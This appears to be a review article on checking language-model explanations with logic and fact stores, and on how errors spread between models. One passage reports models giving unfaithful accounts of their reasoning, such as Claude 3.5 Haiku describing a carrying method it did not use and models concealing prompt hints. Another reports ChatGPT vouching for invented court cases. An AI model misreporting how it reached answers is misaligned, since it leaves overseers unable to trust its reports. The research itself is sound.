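# Symbolic Grounding of Language Model Explanations: Stopping Errors from Spreading Between Models Without Human Supervision

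## What has to be checked, and what a formal check can show

Symbolic grounding checks the explanations that language models write by translating their statements into formulas of logic. A program tests those formulas against stored facts and rules, and statements that fail are not passed on. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. An *explanation* here means any text a model gives in support of an answer, including the step-by-step reasoning (the "chain of thought") that many models write before they answer.

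Explanations need checking because their readers are increasingly other models. A model may pass its reasoning to another in a team of software agents, leave it in a shared file, or supply it as training text for a successor, often without a person reading it. No single method or research programme provides the whole remedy, but parts of it come from work on verifying explanations, translating language into logic, training models with checked reasoning, and tracing how errors spread between agents.

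Suppose a model writes, "All tetrapods have four limbs; snakes are tetrapods; so snakes have four limbs." The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false. Biologists classify tetrapods by ancestry, so the group includes snakes, which have lost the four limbs of their ancestors, and whales, which have only two.

The model that wrote this is the *sending model*, and any model that reads it or trains on it is a *receiving model*. *Propagation* is the receiving model's adoption of a false statement from the sending model. The receiving model might repeat outright that snakes have four limbs. It might also keep the limb rule as a silent premise and apply it to whales, in an answer that never mentions tetrapods, where the error is much harder to trace. That models do follow one another into wrong answers is a finding of Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large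 reasoning models?*

The limb rule comes from an experiment in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system called Explanation-Refiner. A language model translates an explanation into logic, a second program looks for a proof, and the model rewrites the explanation until the proof succeeds. People then judged the explanations that had passed. They found no false statements on two of the three test sets. On QASC, a set of multiple-choice questions, 2.27% of the explanations refined by GPT-3.5 and 1.82% of those refined by GPT-4 contained a false statement. Most of these errors were over-generalisations, such as the claim that all tetrapods "are defined to have four limbs". Only about 44 and 55 explanations, respectively, had passed the proof stage, so each percentage represents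 a single explanation. The system also started from explanations written by people, and the error rate may be quite different for text that a model writes from scratch.

To catch the limb rule, a program needs a *fact store* to compare it with. This can be a database, a knowledge graph (a network of things and the relations between them), a set of rules, or a source document. For the snake example, the program would mainly need the entry "no snake has four limbs".

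### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Methods of this kind are often called "unsupervised", which can mean three things. In machine learning, it usually means that training uses no labels marking examples as right or wrong. It can also mean that no person reviews an explanation when one model passes it to another. In the strongest sense, no person made the fact store either. From here on, an *unsupervised setting* is one where no person labels or reviews the individual explanations, regardless of who made the fact store.

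Most proposals need no labels or reviewers but still rely on facts that people compiled. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system that checks a chain of thought one step at a time, relies on such facts less than most. It needs no curated database because it draws its premises from the context that accompanies a question or from common sense. But a person usually wrote that context, and a model might supply the limb rule as common sense.

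A formal check can also rely on labels without anyone noticing. When Quan and colleagues tested Explanation-Refiner on multiple-choice questions, they built each statement to be proved from the known correct answer. Outside a test, nobody supplies that answer, so the statement is built from the sending model's answer instead, and the system looks for an explanation that proves it even if it is wrong.

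### The logic behind the check

A formal check needs only a little logic. A *predicate* is a property or relation that holds of some things and not of others: Tetrapod(x) means "x is a tetrapod". The sign ∀x means "for all x" and ∃x means "there is at least one x". An arrow stands for "if … then", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". The limb rule becomes:

∀x (Tetrapod(x) → FourLimbs(x))

This means that if anything is a tetrapod, it has four limbs. "Some tetrapods have four limbs" needs a different connective as well as a different quantifier, and is written ∃x (Tetrapod(x) ∧ FourLimbs(x)). A translator who mixes the two patterns and writes ∀x (Tetrapod(x) ∧ FourLimbs(x)) has stated that everything is a four-limbed tetrapod.

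A set of statements *entails* a further statement if no possible situation makes the whole set true and the further statement false. The symbol for this is ⊨. Quan and colleagues use it to define a valid explanation. They start with a premise p, which describes a given situation, and a hypothesis h, which someone wants to conclude. The explanation E is the set of facts that should carry a reader from p to h, and it is valid if and only if

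p ∪ E ⊨ h

where ∪ simply pools the statements. In one of their examples, p is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background" and h is "A woman is playing an instrument". The explanation is the single fact that a violin is an instrument. Without it the entailment fails, since nothing in p connects violins with instruments.

For the snake example, treat the classification of snakes as given and the limb rule as the sending model's contribution:

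- p: ∀x (Snake(x) → Tetrapod(x))
- E: ∀x (Tetrapod(x) → FourLimbs(x))
- h: ∀x (Snake(x) → FourLimbs(x))

Any snake is a tetrapod by p and therefore has four limbs by E, so h holds for all snakes. The explanation is *valid* because its conclusion follows from its premises. It is not *sound* in the logicians' sense, which also requires every premise to be true. The literature uses the word more loosely. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), which presents an improved system named Faithful-Refiner, calls an explanation sound as soon as a program finds a proof, so the snake argument would count as sound too.

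Two kinds of program can do the checking. A *theorem prover*, such as Isabelle or Lean, searches for a formal proof or verifies an existing one. Both of the systems just described use Isabelle, with the explanation as axioms, the premise as an assumption and the hypothesis as the goal. A *constraint solver*, such as Z3, determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It can test entailment by checking p, E and the denial of h, which here is ∃x (Snake(x) ∧ ¬FourLimbs(x)), "some snake lacks four limbs". If these formulas cannot all be true together, then h must be true whenever p and E are, which is what entailment means. *VeriCoT* uses Z3 in this way, and also to detect a step that contradicts what the system has already accepted.

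An explanation can be correct even if the prover finds no proof. In an example from Quan and colleagues, the premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench, and the explanation adds that a man and a woman are at the park. Isabelle cannot derive "people outside" because no axiom states that men and women are people, or that a park is outdoors. Human readers fill such gaps without noticing. A prover may also fail to find a proof because it runs out of time.

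A successful proof can also be worthless, because contradictory premises entail every statement (logicians call this the principle of explosion). No situation makes all the premises true, so none makes them true and the conclusion false. Faithful-Refiner checks for contradictions by replacing the conclusion with the constant "False" and trying to prove that. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict one another.

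Comparison with the fact store can miss a conflict. If Z3 is given the formulas for p and E together with the entry "no snake has four limbs", ∀x (Snake(x) → ¬FourLimbs(x)), it finds no contradiction. All three formulas are true in a world without snakes, because no snake exists there to serve as a counterexample. The contradiction appears only if the store also records that at least one snake exists. Even then, the solver shows only that the formulas cannot all be true. A person or a further rule must still decide whether to give up the limb rule, the classification of snakes or the store's entry, based on how much each source can be trusted.

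### Four properties that come apart

Validity and the truth of the premises matter here, and so does *faithful translation*, which means that the formal version must keep the meaning of the original text, including any errors. The limb rule is false, so a faithful translation of it is a false formula. "Faithful" can also describe an explanation that matches the sending model's own computation, which is a separate property. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines such an explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate.

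In each row of the table exactly one of the four properties fails.

| Explanation and circumstances | Valid | Premises true | Translation faithful | Matches the model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tetrapods have four limbs; snakes are tetrapods; so snakes have four limbs." The model reasoned this way and the translation is literal. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Some tetrapods have four limbs; snakes are tetrapods; so snakes have four limbs." The model reasoned this way and the translation is literal. | no | yes | yes | yes |
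| "All tetrapods are vertebrates; snakes are tetrapods; so snakes are vertebrates." The model reasoned this way, but the translation has "some" in place of "all". | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same argument about vertebrates, with a literal translation, but the model took its answer from a hint in the prompt. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A prover tests only whether the formal version of an argument is valid. If "some" replaces "all" in the formal version of the argument about vertebrates, the prover rejects a good explanation, which is wasteful but doesn't harm the receiving model. The same error in the limb rule is dangerous if a program looks up premises one by one. The program approves "Some tetrapods have four limbs" because it is true. The receiving model then gets the original sentence, which still has "all".

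Quan and colleagues point out that provers cannot detect wrong quantifiers, and a wrong one may even help a proof succeed. Faithful-Refiner therefore has a language model check the quantifiers in the formulas against real-world knowledge, to prevent axioms such as "all animals are mammals". This makes the formulas truer, but it can also make them worse translations of the text. For the limb rule, it would replace a false formula that matches the text with a true one that does not. A system that corrects the formula therefore has to correct the sentence too. Testing a translation without a human reader is a separate problem.

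Most research on explanations has been about whether they are faithful to the model's computation, and Barez and colleagues collect evidence that they often are not. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, though other researchers caution that tests of this kind can overstate the problem. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

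Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a reason to expect such mismatches. To explain an earlier output, a model generates more text, with no access to the weights and activations behind the original. The explanation therefore has no more authority than the answer it supports. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and named the legal databases where they could be found. Searching those databases would have checked the cases against a fact store.

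An explanation can also match the computation but get the facts wrong. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) illustrates both faults with invented film recommendations. One system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it, but gives the film's spy hero as the reason. The film does have a spy hero, but that is not why the system recommended it. Another system compares the contents of films, and its explanation correctly gives shared content as the reason but wrongly states that *The Bourne Identity* and *Casino Royale* are both set in Paris.

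An explanation that misstates how the sending model works is a serious defect for anyone auditing that model, but it matters less for protecting the receiving model, which gets only the text. A model that learns addition from Haiku's description learns a correct method, whatever method Haiku itself used. But an accurate report of a computation that used the limb rule still passes on a false rule. Barez and colleagues allow for this by not strictly requiring a faithful explanation to be logically correct, since the model may have reasoned badly. Pal and colleagues also treat an explanation's effect on other models as a separate question from whether it is faithful to the model that wrote it.

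An explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation matters somewhat more when the formal check is incomplete. If half the statements in an explanation can't be translated into logic, the receiving model has to take them on trust, and it has less reason to trust them if the explanation doesn't show the real source of the answer.

### Other uses of the word "grounding"

Symbolic grounding is different from the older *symbol grounding problem*, despite the similar name. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, and not just to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to more strings. He proposed tying elementary symbols to sensory representations, such as learned detectors for the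 features that distinguish a horse from everything else.

Checking an explanation against a fact store does not tie its symbols to the things they stand for. Isabelle finds the same proof if Snake, Tetrapod and FourLimbs are replaced with A, B and C throughout. If the translated explanation uses the predicate FourLimbs and the fact store uses HasFourLegs, the program treats the two as unrelated and misses the conflict over snakes unless someone adds a rule linking the predicates.

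*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of grounding in the literature. The closest to the sense used here is epistemic grounding, a relation between linguistic expressions and the information in a knowledge base. The classic example they give is MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that searched a base of medical facts and rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. They also include language models that retrieve information from an external database.

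Retrieval, however, usually adds documents to the prompt before the model writes, and the model can still ignore or misread them. A symbolic check runs after the model writes and can reject the result. For example, a zoology page in the prompt makes the claim about snakes less likely, while a program can use the same page, translated into a fact store, to block the claim.

Either way, the result depends on the quality of the source. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around Harnad's problem without solving it, by drawing on text whose words already have meaning for the people who wrote it. They say an output hallucinates if it contains a proposition that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable content on the matter. By this definition, even a true output can be a hallucination. In one of their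 examples, a customer-service bot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a programming question from general knowledge, but the material it is meant to rely on does not support the answer. A false output can also have support, which is more worrying for a fact store. If the store contains a schoolbook sentence that all tetrapods have four limbs and no entry about the limbs of snakes, the snake argument is valid, its premises match the store, its translation is exact, and the check accepts it.

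## How a wrong explanation changes another model's answer

A false statement that passes a check causes harm only if the receiving model accepts it. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask the receiving model the same question with and without the sending model's explanation, then compare the answers. The clearest sign that an error has spread is when the receiving model answers correctly without the explanation but gives the specific wrong answer the explanation supports after seeing it.

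The comparison can mislead because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again, so some of the changes would have happened anyway. Most explanations also end by stating an answer, which the receiving model can copy without using the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems but changed the final line to a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) followed the wrong line so often that their accuracy dropped to almost zero.

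### Reasoning moved from one model to another

Pal and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence in one model's reasoning that stated the answer. Their models all write their reasoning between two markers before they answer. The researchers placed the remaining text between a second model's markers, and that model then had to answer straight away. The five models were Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, where the last number gives the parameters in billions.

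The models answered 100 questions from each of two datasets. In MedCalc-Bench, the model has to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. In Instruction Induction, it sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to give the instruction that connects them.

Sharing reasoning made the models agree more often. On MedCalc-Bench, the rate at which two models gave the same answer rose from 25% to 66%. On Instruction Induction, reasoning combined from several models raised it from 54% to 62%. In some of the new agreements on MedCalc-Bench, the models gave the same wrong answer, even where the shared text never mentioned it.

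When models received another model's reasoning, their accuracy on MedCalc-Bench moved towards that model's accuracy. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each receiving model got right.

| Reasoning supplied | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| The model's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| From Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
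| From OpenThinker-7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| From QwQ-32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |

GPT-OSS-20B got 45 questions right with no reasoning and 24 with the smallest model's reasoning. It barely needed its own reasoning, so the borrowed text must have caused the drop. Good reasoning can also improve another model's answers. Nemotron went from 14 right answers to 34 with reasoning from QwQ-32B. On Instruction Induction, where the score reflects how close an answer is in meaning to a reference, borrowed reasoning made little difference to accuracy.

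Pal and colleagues also ran the test with the answers left in. GPT-OSS-20B got 21 right with Nemotron's full text and 24 with the answers removed, so nearly all of the harm to that model came from the reasoning. The stated answer mattered more for QwQ-32B, which got 22 right with it and 30 without. Deleting the answer may not hide it completely, because the steps of a calculation stay in the text and the receiving model may have only the last sum left to do.

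The receiving model also saw the text presented as its own thinking, which might make it more likely to accept the text. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes a way to isolate this effect by showing a model the same text either as its own earlier turn or as a quotation from someone else.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

A system without human reviewers might treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. This works if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time and, when wrong, pick at random among the same ten wrong answers. They agree on the right answer in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and on a wrong one in 3.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1), so when they agree, they are right about 82% of the time. If the second model instead copies the first model's answer, they always agree but are right only 40% of the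 time.

The second pattern is common in the MedCalc-Bench results. The five models' average accuracy never rose above 41%, whichever reasoning they shared. Two models can't agree on the right answer more often than either is right, so at least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must be on wrong answers.

Models can agree more without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and passed its reasoning to the same five models before and after this training. Agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. A Llama model trained the same way improved on both measures.

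Human raters may also miss the problem. Fifteen researchers rated explanations from four set-ups, and their ratings were more closely related to agreement between models than to accuracy. However, four set-ups are too few to establish a pattern.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models abandoned right answers when all their peers were wrong much more readily than they abandoned wrong answers when all their peers were right.

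### When the receiving model could have answered alone

In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the receiving model had no chance to do its own reasoning. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave the receiving model a better chance by providing the documents or database description it needed. They looked at questions that the model answered correctly on its own in at least two of three attempts. The model then read a message from another model, containing both reasoning and an answer.

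Across five receiving models and five sets of questions, the messages turned 297 of 2,667 right answers (about 11%) into wrong ones. In the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32%. These rates cover correct messages too. Since about 90% of the changes followed a wrong message, the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the changed answers, and 77 matched the sending model's wrong answer.

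Chance explains little of this effect. When writing database queries, GPT-4o-mini changed 17 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the other model's message, and 2 when it tried again without the message.

The obvious precautions did not work reliably. Where the researchers had enough data to tell, neither labelling the message as unverified tool output nor telling the model to put the evidence first made a measurable difference. Letting the model answer before it saw the message did not protect it either. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the written reasoning the researchers studied, the models usually cited the right evidence but still gave the wrong answer from the message. Putting the facts in the receiving model's prompt therefore does not replace checking the message against them.

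The stated answer alone can influence the receiving model. When Gong and colleagues changed an explanation's conclusion but not its reasoning, the receiving model's answers shifted significantly in four of nine tests. The effect was stronger when the reasoning supported the conclusion.

Blocking messages can also do harm, because correct ones help. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A filter has to be more accurate when the sending model is better. On the database task, where 61% of the messages were wrong, Gong and colleagues calculate that a filter does more good than harm only if at least 66% of the messages it removes are wrong. On a set of questions where 13% of the messages were wrong, the threshold is 94%.

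A message with a wrong answer can also contain useful steps. On one set of hard questions, wrong-answer messages from the model Kimi K2.6 lowered the receiving model's accuracy by 23 points on questions it could answer alone and raised it by 19 points on questions it could not. In most of the messages that helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) also found that messages with wrong answers can help or harm the model that reads them.

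This is a reason to check individual statements instead of accepting or rejecting whole messages. Gong and colleagues also found that telling the receiving model exactly where the error was helped more than a general warning, and that pointing to the wrong place did not help at all. The researchers already knew where the errors were, but a working system would have to find them.

### Teachers that help and teachers that mislead

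Experiments of this kind predate the current reasoning models. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) treated the sending model as a teacher and the receiving model as a student. They tested the pair mainly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?" The student answered from either its own explanation or the teacher's, which supplied relevant facts but not the answer.

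The smaller model, Flan-T5-Large, got 58% right with its own explanations and 63% with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. Flan-T5-XL fell from 68% to 62% when it used Flan-T5-Large's explanations instead of its own. Explanations from a weaker model also harmed a stronger one in the MedCalc-Bench experiment three years later.

The teacher could also choose which questions to explain. It used the right answers and a few of the student's attempts to estimate how much each explanation would raise the student's confidence in the right answer, then started with the questions that had the largest estimated gains. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher had explained 40% of the questions, and was still 69% when it had explained 80%.

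The student's overall score fell to 63% over the last fifth of the questions. A drop of that size means that, on balance, roughly a third of those questions went from right to wrong. The student would have done better on them with its own explanations.

Saha and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the teacher first explained the questions where its explanations were likely to do the most harm. The student's accuracy fell to 53% after the teacher had explained a fifth of the questions, and to about 51%, roughly chance for a yes-or-no question, after three fifths. This shows how much a teacher can lower a student's accuracy through its choice of questions. Once the teacher had explained every question, accuracy was back at 62%.

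False content had a much smaller effect. In a separate test, the researchers gave the teacher false explanations to imitate, including one with the claim that strawberries grow high up on a tree. With the explanations the teacher then wrote, the student scored about 2 points lower than with an honest teacher. It still did better than the 58% it scored alone, so many of the explanations must have remained useful.

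In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) later asked models to write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. The explanations made those answers more convincing to people and to two of the three models that served as judges. Many of the explanations relied on favourable facts or changed the question without saying so. A favourable fact may be true, so a program that looks up statements one at a time would accept it. Trying to prove the conclusion is more likely to expose the gap in the argument.

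### When errors do little harm

Wrong explanations barely change the accuracy of some receiving models. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 five worked examples before each test question, with explanations that GPT-3.5 had written itself. In one version, GPT-3.5 had written the explanations to justify randomly chosen wrong answers. These examples lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three test sets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.4%.

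The style of the examples mattered far more than whether they were correct. Llama2-7B scored 30.6% with its own explanations as examples, but only 18.1% with explanations from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that examples mainly show a model how to phrase its reasoning.

But accuracy on new questions is a narrow test of whether errors spread. A model that has received a false claim about one drug can still correctly answer a question about a different illness, and it might repeat the claim when that drug comes up.

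A student model can also be more accurate than its teacher. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) used an 11-billion-parameter model to write explanations for film and business recommendations, then trained a 140-million-parameter model on them. People rated how well the film explanations were grounded in fact and in the user's viewing history. The student scored 4.12 out of 5 and the teacher 2.92.

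In one case, the teacher wrote that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. The student instead called *Back to the Future* a science fiction film from 1985 that suited the user's taste for the genre. But when Zhang gave the student a randomly chosen film, *Seven Samurai*, it wrongly described the film as "a comedy about sex and relationships".

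Models that act as judges also resist some errors. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that inserting false statements into a chain of reasoning made almost all judges less likely to accept the final answer. The effect depended on where the statements appeared. In one test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of answers when the false statements came at the start and 86% when the same statements came at the end. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect, which suggests that the judges were not reliably finding each one.

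### What separates these cases

One difference between the experiments is whether the explanation concerned the question being answered. In those of Pal, Gong and their colleagues, it did, so a false step could lead directly to a false answer. Zhao and colleagues used examples about other questions, so an error in them had to be general enough to apply to the new question too. The claim that all tetrapods have four limbs is general enough, unlike a mistake in one patient's calculation.

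Training differs from prompting because a model in training sees many explanations and does not have to act on any single one. Zhang suggests that the small student lacked the capacity to reproduce all its training data, so it learned the common patterns and treated the wildest errors as noise. Zhang did not test this by varying the student's size. If so, training offers little protection against an error that the teacher makes every time, because the student would learn that error as a pattern. Training does not filter out mistakes in general either. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), accuracy fell by about 12 points when half of the training examples contained reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

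Larger models are better at resisting the crudest errors. In Garcia's test, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed the wrong final line 30% of the time, compared with 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. But all five receiving models in the study by Gong and colleagues, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, gave up right answers on at least one set of questions.

High test scores don't guarantee that a model will recover from irrelevant reasoning inserted into its work either. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 models working on problems they could solve and inserted reasoning about a different question. On mathematics, AM-Thinking-32B had the best test scores of the 15 but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model, recovered 98.4% of the time. The inserted text was irrelevant but not necessarily false, so the experiment measures how easily models are distracted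 more than whether they believe wrong explanations.

The plausibility of the error probably matters too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let ν(v) be the probability that the sending model, when it is wrong, gives the answer v. Let q(v) be the probability that the receiving model assigns to v before it reads anything. The cross-entropy of the two is

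H(ν, q) = −Σ ν(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the possible wrong answers. H is low when the sending model tends to make errors that the receiving model already considers likely, and the theory predicts that such errors will be adopted more often. Two sending models with the same error rate can therefore pose different risks to the same receiving model.

By this reasoning, a receiving model is more likely to reject the link between *Back to the Future* and *The Wizard of Oz* than the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is true of most familiar tetrapods. A fact store is most useful against plausible errors like the tetrapod claim. A second model is a poor substitute, because a model trained on similar text is likely to accept the same errors.

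## Choosing the facts to check against

A fact store can expose only errors that contradict its contents, so the choice of store matters as much as the logic. The main options are a public knowledge graph, an ontology, the task's source documents, hand-written rules, and general knowledge supplied by a model.

The usual choice of public knowledge graph is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. It stores facts as *triples* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, was born in, Ulm). *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) reports that it holds about 100 million entities and 1.2 billion statements.

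An *ontology* formally describes one field through general axioms, such as "no snake has four limbs", and facts about individuals. Hand-written rules are formulas of the same kind without the rest of the ontology, so they take less work to produce but cover only what their author thought of. Source documents, such as a patient's notes, are the most directly relevant to the question, but a program has to translate them into formal facts first.

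A model can also write the store of facts. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things named in its answers, and so on for 70 days. The result, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples and cost $6,992 in model fees. Human checkers compared 200 of the triples with web pages and found 94.5% true and 2% false. In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), an earlier store built with GPT-4.1, only about 75% of triples were correct. YAGO, an established knowledge graph, has a validated accuracy above 95%. Google reportedly held back its Knowledge Vault partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

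| Fact store | Coverage | Freshness | Cost | Who vouches for the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Very broad, but patchy on obscure subjects | Editors can update it at any time, but some entries are out of date | Free to use; the work behind it is worth millions | Volunteer editors, often with a reference |
| Ontology | One field, including its general rules | Depends on the last revision | Experts' time, for every field | The experts who wrote it |
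| Source documents | Only what the documents state | As recent as the documents | Low, apart from translation | The documents' authors |
| Hand-written rules | Only cases the author foresaw | Depends on the last revision | The author's time, for every rule | The author |
| Model-made store | Broad, including obscure subjects | Fixed when the model was trained | Thousands of dollars for millions of facts | Nobody; GPTKB 2.0 has no references |

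The model-made store has a clear advantage in coverage. Of 1,000 entities sampled from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, and most of the missing entities were real.

### Comparing a text with a knowledge graph

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) checks a text by turning it into a graph and comparing that graph with a reference graph. A language model first works out which words refer to the same thing, then extracts triples from the text. To build the reference graph, the system links each name to a Wikidata item and retrieves the relations between those items. The language model adds triples from the items' Wikidata and Wikipedia descriptions. When the task comes with a source document, the model builds the reference graph from that instead.

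The reference graph usually contains much more than the text mentions, so the system keeps only the closest match for each claim. It finds the match by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase. It also groups labels with similar embeddings, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same label. This keeps the system from flagging differences in wording as errors, but it could hide a real error if "four limbs" and "no limbs" were put in the same group.

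KEA Explain compares the two graphs using a *graph kernel*, a function that measures how similar two graphs are. Its kernel, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, counts the labels that the graphs share. It then replaces each node's label with a new one that combines the old label with those of the node's neighbours, and counts again. After a few rounds, two labels match only if their surroundings also match.

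Suppose a text gives France's capital as Paris and its currency as the franc, while the reference graph has Paris and the euro. Relations count as labels too, so each graph has five: France, capital, Paris, currency, and either franc or euro. Four of them match at the start. After one round only three match, because "currency" now includes its neighbour's label. After two rounds "France" differs as well, which leaves two. The kernel adds up the matches:

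k(G₁, G₂) = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9

Either graph scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 when compared with itself, so the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 is

9 / √(15 × 15) = 0.6

The system flags a text if its similarity falls below a threshold. Half the claims in this example are wrong, but its similarity of 0.6 is above every threshold Haskins and Adams tested. Their system runs five rounds, which would lower the score, but a single false statement in a long and otherwise accurate text may still have little effect on it.

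To explain a mismatch, the system looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital, Rome) and (France, capital city, Paris). It lists the changes that would correct the text (delete Rome, add Paris), and GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a paragraph. One news summary said that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck. The system's explanation noted that, according to the article, he had broken his wrist by punching a locker. Ratings of 20 such explanations averaged 4.85 out of 5 for the worst errors and 3.15 for the mildest, so the explanations were least helpful for subtle errors.

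Haskins and Adams tested the system with source documents on two sets of news summaries that people had already judged for consistency with the original articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inconsistent summaries flagged and the share of consistent ones passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The system scored 0.761 on SummEval (1,600 summaries) and 0.711 on QAGS-C (235 summaries), while the best competing method scored 0.792 and 0.781. Only about 28% of the summaries that the system flagged on SummEval were inconsistent with their articles.

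When the system checked sentences against Wikidata, it hardly distinguished true from false. The test set, WikiBio, has 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, 73% of them inaccurate. The system flagged 98% of the inaccurate sentences but also more than 90% of the accurate ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.523. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, was 0.841, slightly below the 0.844 that flagging every sentence would have scored. Haskins and Adams blame the false alarms mainly on obscure subjects that Wikidata lacks or that the system links to the wrong item.

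The threshold is also hard to set without human supervision. The best value was 0.15 on SummEval, 0.3 on WikiBio and 0.5 on QAGS-C, and the researchers found each one using that dataset's human labels.

### Returning a conflict to the model

An ontology allows a stricter test than similarity. *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) proposes translating a model's answer into the ontology's formal language and testing whether the answer and the ontology can both be true. If they can't, a program extracts a minimal inconsistent set, a group of statements that contradict one another but would stop doing so if any one were removed. The program then translates the conflict into plain English and returns it to the model as an objection, and the model answers again.

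Monti and colleagues proposed this as a roadmap and had not tested it. They doubted that the models of 2024 understood logic, especially negation, well enough to respond sensibly, though this is less of a worry with current models.

Suppose an ontology classifies snakes as tetrapods and has the axiom that no snake has four limbs. If a program adds the rule that all tetrapods have four limbs, the class of snakes can no longer have any members. Ontology reasoners can detect this defect, called incoherence, even when the ontology names no individual snake, but Z3's basic consistency test misses it.

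The system then rejects the rule because no snake has four limbs. The model might withdraw the rule, or it might narrow it to "all tetrapods except snakes have four limbs". The new rule is still false, but it passes unless the ontology has an axiom about whales or some other exception.

### Contradicted or merely missing

The ontology check passes any claim the ontology does not contradict, whereas KEA Explain, when it relied on Wikidata, flagged most claims it could not match. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the assumptions behind these opposite policies on missing facts.

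The *closed-world assumption* treats a statement that is missing from the store as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats its truth as unknown. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a store lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a system would answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. The "no" happens to be right, but the same reasoning would wrongly deny that she was a citizen of France. The open-world assumption avoids that mistake, but it means the system can never answer "no" from a store that contains only positive facts.

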